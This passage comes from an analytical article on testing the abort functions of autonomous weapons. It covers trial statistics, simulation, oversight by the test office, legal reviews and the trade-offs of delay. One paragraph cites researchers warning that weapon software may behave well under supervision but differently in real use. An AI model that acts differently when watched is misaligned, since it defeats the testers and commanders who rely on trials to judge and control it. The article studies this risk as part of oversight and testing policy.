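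The third measure is how long it takes to divert the weapon after the information appears. Planners need the distribution of these times as well as the average. If 54 of 60 crews finish within 19 seconds, a planner who wants nine in ten aborts to succeed should treat second 11 of a 30-second flight as the latest the information can appear, even if the average crew needs only 15 seconds. These times can be collected. Druce and colleagues describe a tool, used in Tomahawk experiments, that combines chat messages, data-link traffic and target data from an exercise into one timeline.

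### How many trials are enough

If a weapon fails to abort with probability f, its chance of aborting in all n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. A weapon that fails 5% of the time therefore has about a 4.9% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing 59 trials, so testers who see no failures in 59 trials can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

| Successful aborts, no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
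|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A weapon that fails most of the time could thus still succeed in a single demonstration. The last line matches a US rule for space launches. In the most hazardous cases, the equipment that ends a rocket's flight if it goes off course must have a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Engineers show this by using duplicate parts and testing components on the ground, rather than by flying 2,995 rockets. The same approach would suit a missile's destruct circuit, but it would not suit the analyst who has to notice a bus.

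A test that allows no failures also often rejects good weapons. A weapon whose abort function fails only 2% of the time has just a 30% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. Testers could instead run 181 trials and allow up to four failures, which supports the same claim that the failure rate is below 5%. The 2% weapon would then pass about 70% of the time, but the test would cost three times as much.

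The trials also have to be independent. If six crews each make ten attempts, a badly trained crew may fail repeatedly for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.3 between attempts by the same crew, 60 trials provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. Sixteen successes in a row suggest only that the failure rate is below about 17%. A weapon's software raises the same problem because every copy has the same faults.

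Testing every combination of conditions takes thousands of trials. Even if testers demand high reliability only with 20 or 30 seconds left and a good or intermittent link, the settings in the first table can be combined in 72 ways, which at 59 trials each requires 4,248 trials. Combinatorial testing, which the department's manual lists among its methods, needs only nine well-chosen combinations, or 531 trials, to include every possible pair of settings. However, those nine could miss a fault that appears only when the link is intermittent, the picture is ambiguous and 12 weapons are in flight.

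Testers could also spread 59 trials over all the combinations, but they would learn only the average failure rate for that mix. If one combination in 72 always failed and the rest never did, the average would be 1.4%, and 59 trials drawn at random would have a 44% chance of missing the fault.

### Live firings and simulation

Test programs rarely fire this many live missiles. At an assumed $2 million per missile, 59 firings would cost $118 million and 299 would cost nearly $600 million, not counting ships, aircraft and ranges. Testers also can't send a real child into the target area. They can save missiles by mounting a seeker on an aircraft that flies most of the missile's path, but the aircraft has to turn away before the last seconds, when many aborts would happen.

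The public record on the Tomahawk illustrates how few real flights an abort test is likely to get. Druce and colleagues report that in autumn 2006 controllers used new target information to redirect a missile in flight. The testers kept these early events static for safety. In January 2015 an unmodified missile received updates from an outside source and intercepted a moving ship. New capabilities often share a flight with another test and are tested only after the main objectives are complete. Adding an experiment to a fleet exercise takes about a year, and in 2015 the navy withdrew the destroyer due to carry the equipment because of higher priorities. All these flights were planned demonstrations, so they provide no failure rate for surprise aborts, and neither do Israel's published diversions.

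Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. Testers can repeat the same attack with the bus arriving a second later each time, put civilians in the scene, and cut the link without endangering anyone. According to the guidebook, fast computer simulation can examine autonomous software over trillions of scenarios. Trials with real crews cannot run faster than real time, but a crew in a simulator can still fly several attacks an hour. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in its annual report for fiscal year 2024 that a facility called the Joint Simulation Environment had made it possible to test the F-35 fighter adequately, in realistic scenarios with dense threats.

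A million simulated aborts give a precise failure rate for the simulator. If its video is clearer than the real picture, or its operators sit closer together than they would in a war, the real rate will be higher. Live firings are therefore most useful as a check on the simulation. Suppose the simulator predicts a failure rate of 1% but the true rate is 10%. In 22 live aborts, testers would have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure, which would be a reason to re-examine the model. (One failure would not settle the matter, since a weapon with a 1% failure rate would also produce at least one about 20% of the time.)

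Test results, whether live or simulated, hold only for the conditions that testers sampled. According to the guidebook, the possible combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action number in the "billions to trillions". Engineers can often predict how a metal fin will behave between two tested speeds, but they may have no physical model for predicting how learned software will behave between tested conditions. The software might recognise a bus at noon and at dusk but miss one in afternoon glare.

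Colijn and Podar conclude that testing cannot make autonomous weapons reliably controllable, because testers cannot measure a behaviour they have not thought to look for. They also warn of software that behaves well under supervision but differently in use. Their scenarios are hypothetical, but their objection is sound against broad claims such as "this weapon always obeys an abort". It has less force against the claim that a separate destruct circuit works when it receives a valid signal, because engineers can test that without predicting what the learned software will do. Testers can reduce the risk that software behaves differently in use by making trials hard for it to distinguish from combat.

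### A smaller test office

The armed services run most operational tests, and DOT&E independently checks their work. Under the directive, DOT&E evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met testing standards. It also decides what data to collect and which changes need new tests after initial operational testing, so it has a say in whether a software update that affects an abort function is tested again.

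In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that the office did redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Removing duplicate reviews need not weaken a test, but tests of how a system handles late changes are new and nobody is explicitly required to run them, so they depend on officials having time to ask for them. With about half the staff, the office is more likely to ask only for the tests that the rules already specify.

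Outsiders cannot easily measure how the cut affected abort testing, because there is no public list of such tests from before it. As a first step, it would help if the office published how many late-change trials each programme ran and how many aborts failed, leaving out details useful to an enemy.

### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". It does not prescribe tests or require states to publish their reviews. In Britain, lawyers at the defence ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out these reviews.

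The United States has not joined the Protocol but conducts its own reviews. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding. The first review comes too early for test results, but lawyers can still use it to influence the design. For instance, they can ask why a missile meant for use near towns has no data link, which may be very expensive to add by the time of the second review.

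Abort test results are more useful to a legal reviewer for setting conditions on a weapon's use than for deciding whether to reject it. A lawyer would seldom reject a weapon outright for lacking an abort function, because that alone does not make it unlawful. If crews need 19 seconds to stop a missile, the reviewer could recommend against firing it into places where people often appear less than 19 seconds before impact. This only works if the recommendation reaches the people who plan attacks. The reviewer also needs results from conditions like those where the weapon will be used, since a 95% success rate in the desert is poor evidence of how often aborts would succeed in a market.

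Learning software complicates the legal review because it may have changed since the lawyers examined the weapon. The US directive requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new weapons. An armed force could decide in advance that both lawyers and testers will re-examine any update that slows aborts by more than, say, two seconds.

### The cost of delay

Strict testing can lead to more deaths if it delays a weapon that would reduce harm. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting functions can strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The guidebook gives an example of the dilemma but does not resolve it. In the example, commanders badly want an autonomous system for an upcoming operation, and using it at once could save lives, but it has already shown some unintended behaviour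 and has not been tested in some of the expected conditions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. A force makes 100 strikes a month, and its present weapon kills ten civilians in every 100 strikes. A new weapon would kill six if it works properly, but 16 if its abort function has a hidden fault. Without a proper test, the force would need a year of combat to discover the fault. A test would take six months and find it. These are the effects over the first year, compared with keeping the old weapon:

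| Choice | New weapon is sound | New weapon has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Field now | 48 fewer deaths | 72 more deaths |
| Test for six months first | 24 fewer deaths | No change |

Fielding the weapon at once saves more lives on average than testing it first only if the chance of a fault is below 25%. The case for fielding it at once is therefore strong for a small change to a proven weapon and weak for new software in an unfamiliar setting. The case is weaker still if the fault would take more than a year to find. That is likely with aborts, because a missed abort may look like an ordinary strike unless somebody reviews the recording.

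Some delay comes from approvals rather than testing. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons. Soldiers under drone attack have good reason to want those weapons quickly, and the Pentagon can speed up paperwork without running fewer trials.

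Armed forces can also field a weapon in stages. The guidebook recommends task-based certification, in which a system receives approval for particular tasks as evidence accumulates, much as a pilot qualifies for one kind of mission before another. An anti-radar munition could enter service for attacks on warships far from civilian shipping while trials over towns continued. Commanders would gain some of its benefits early, provided they did not use it over towns until those trials were complete.
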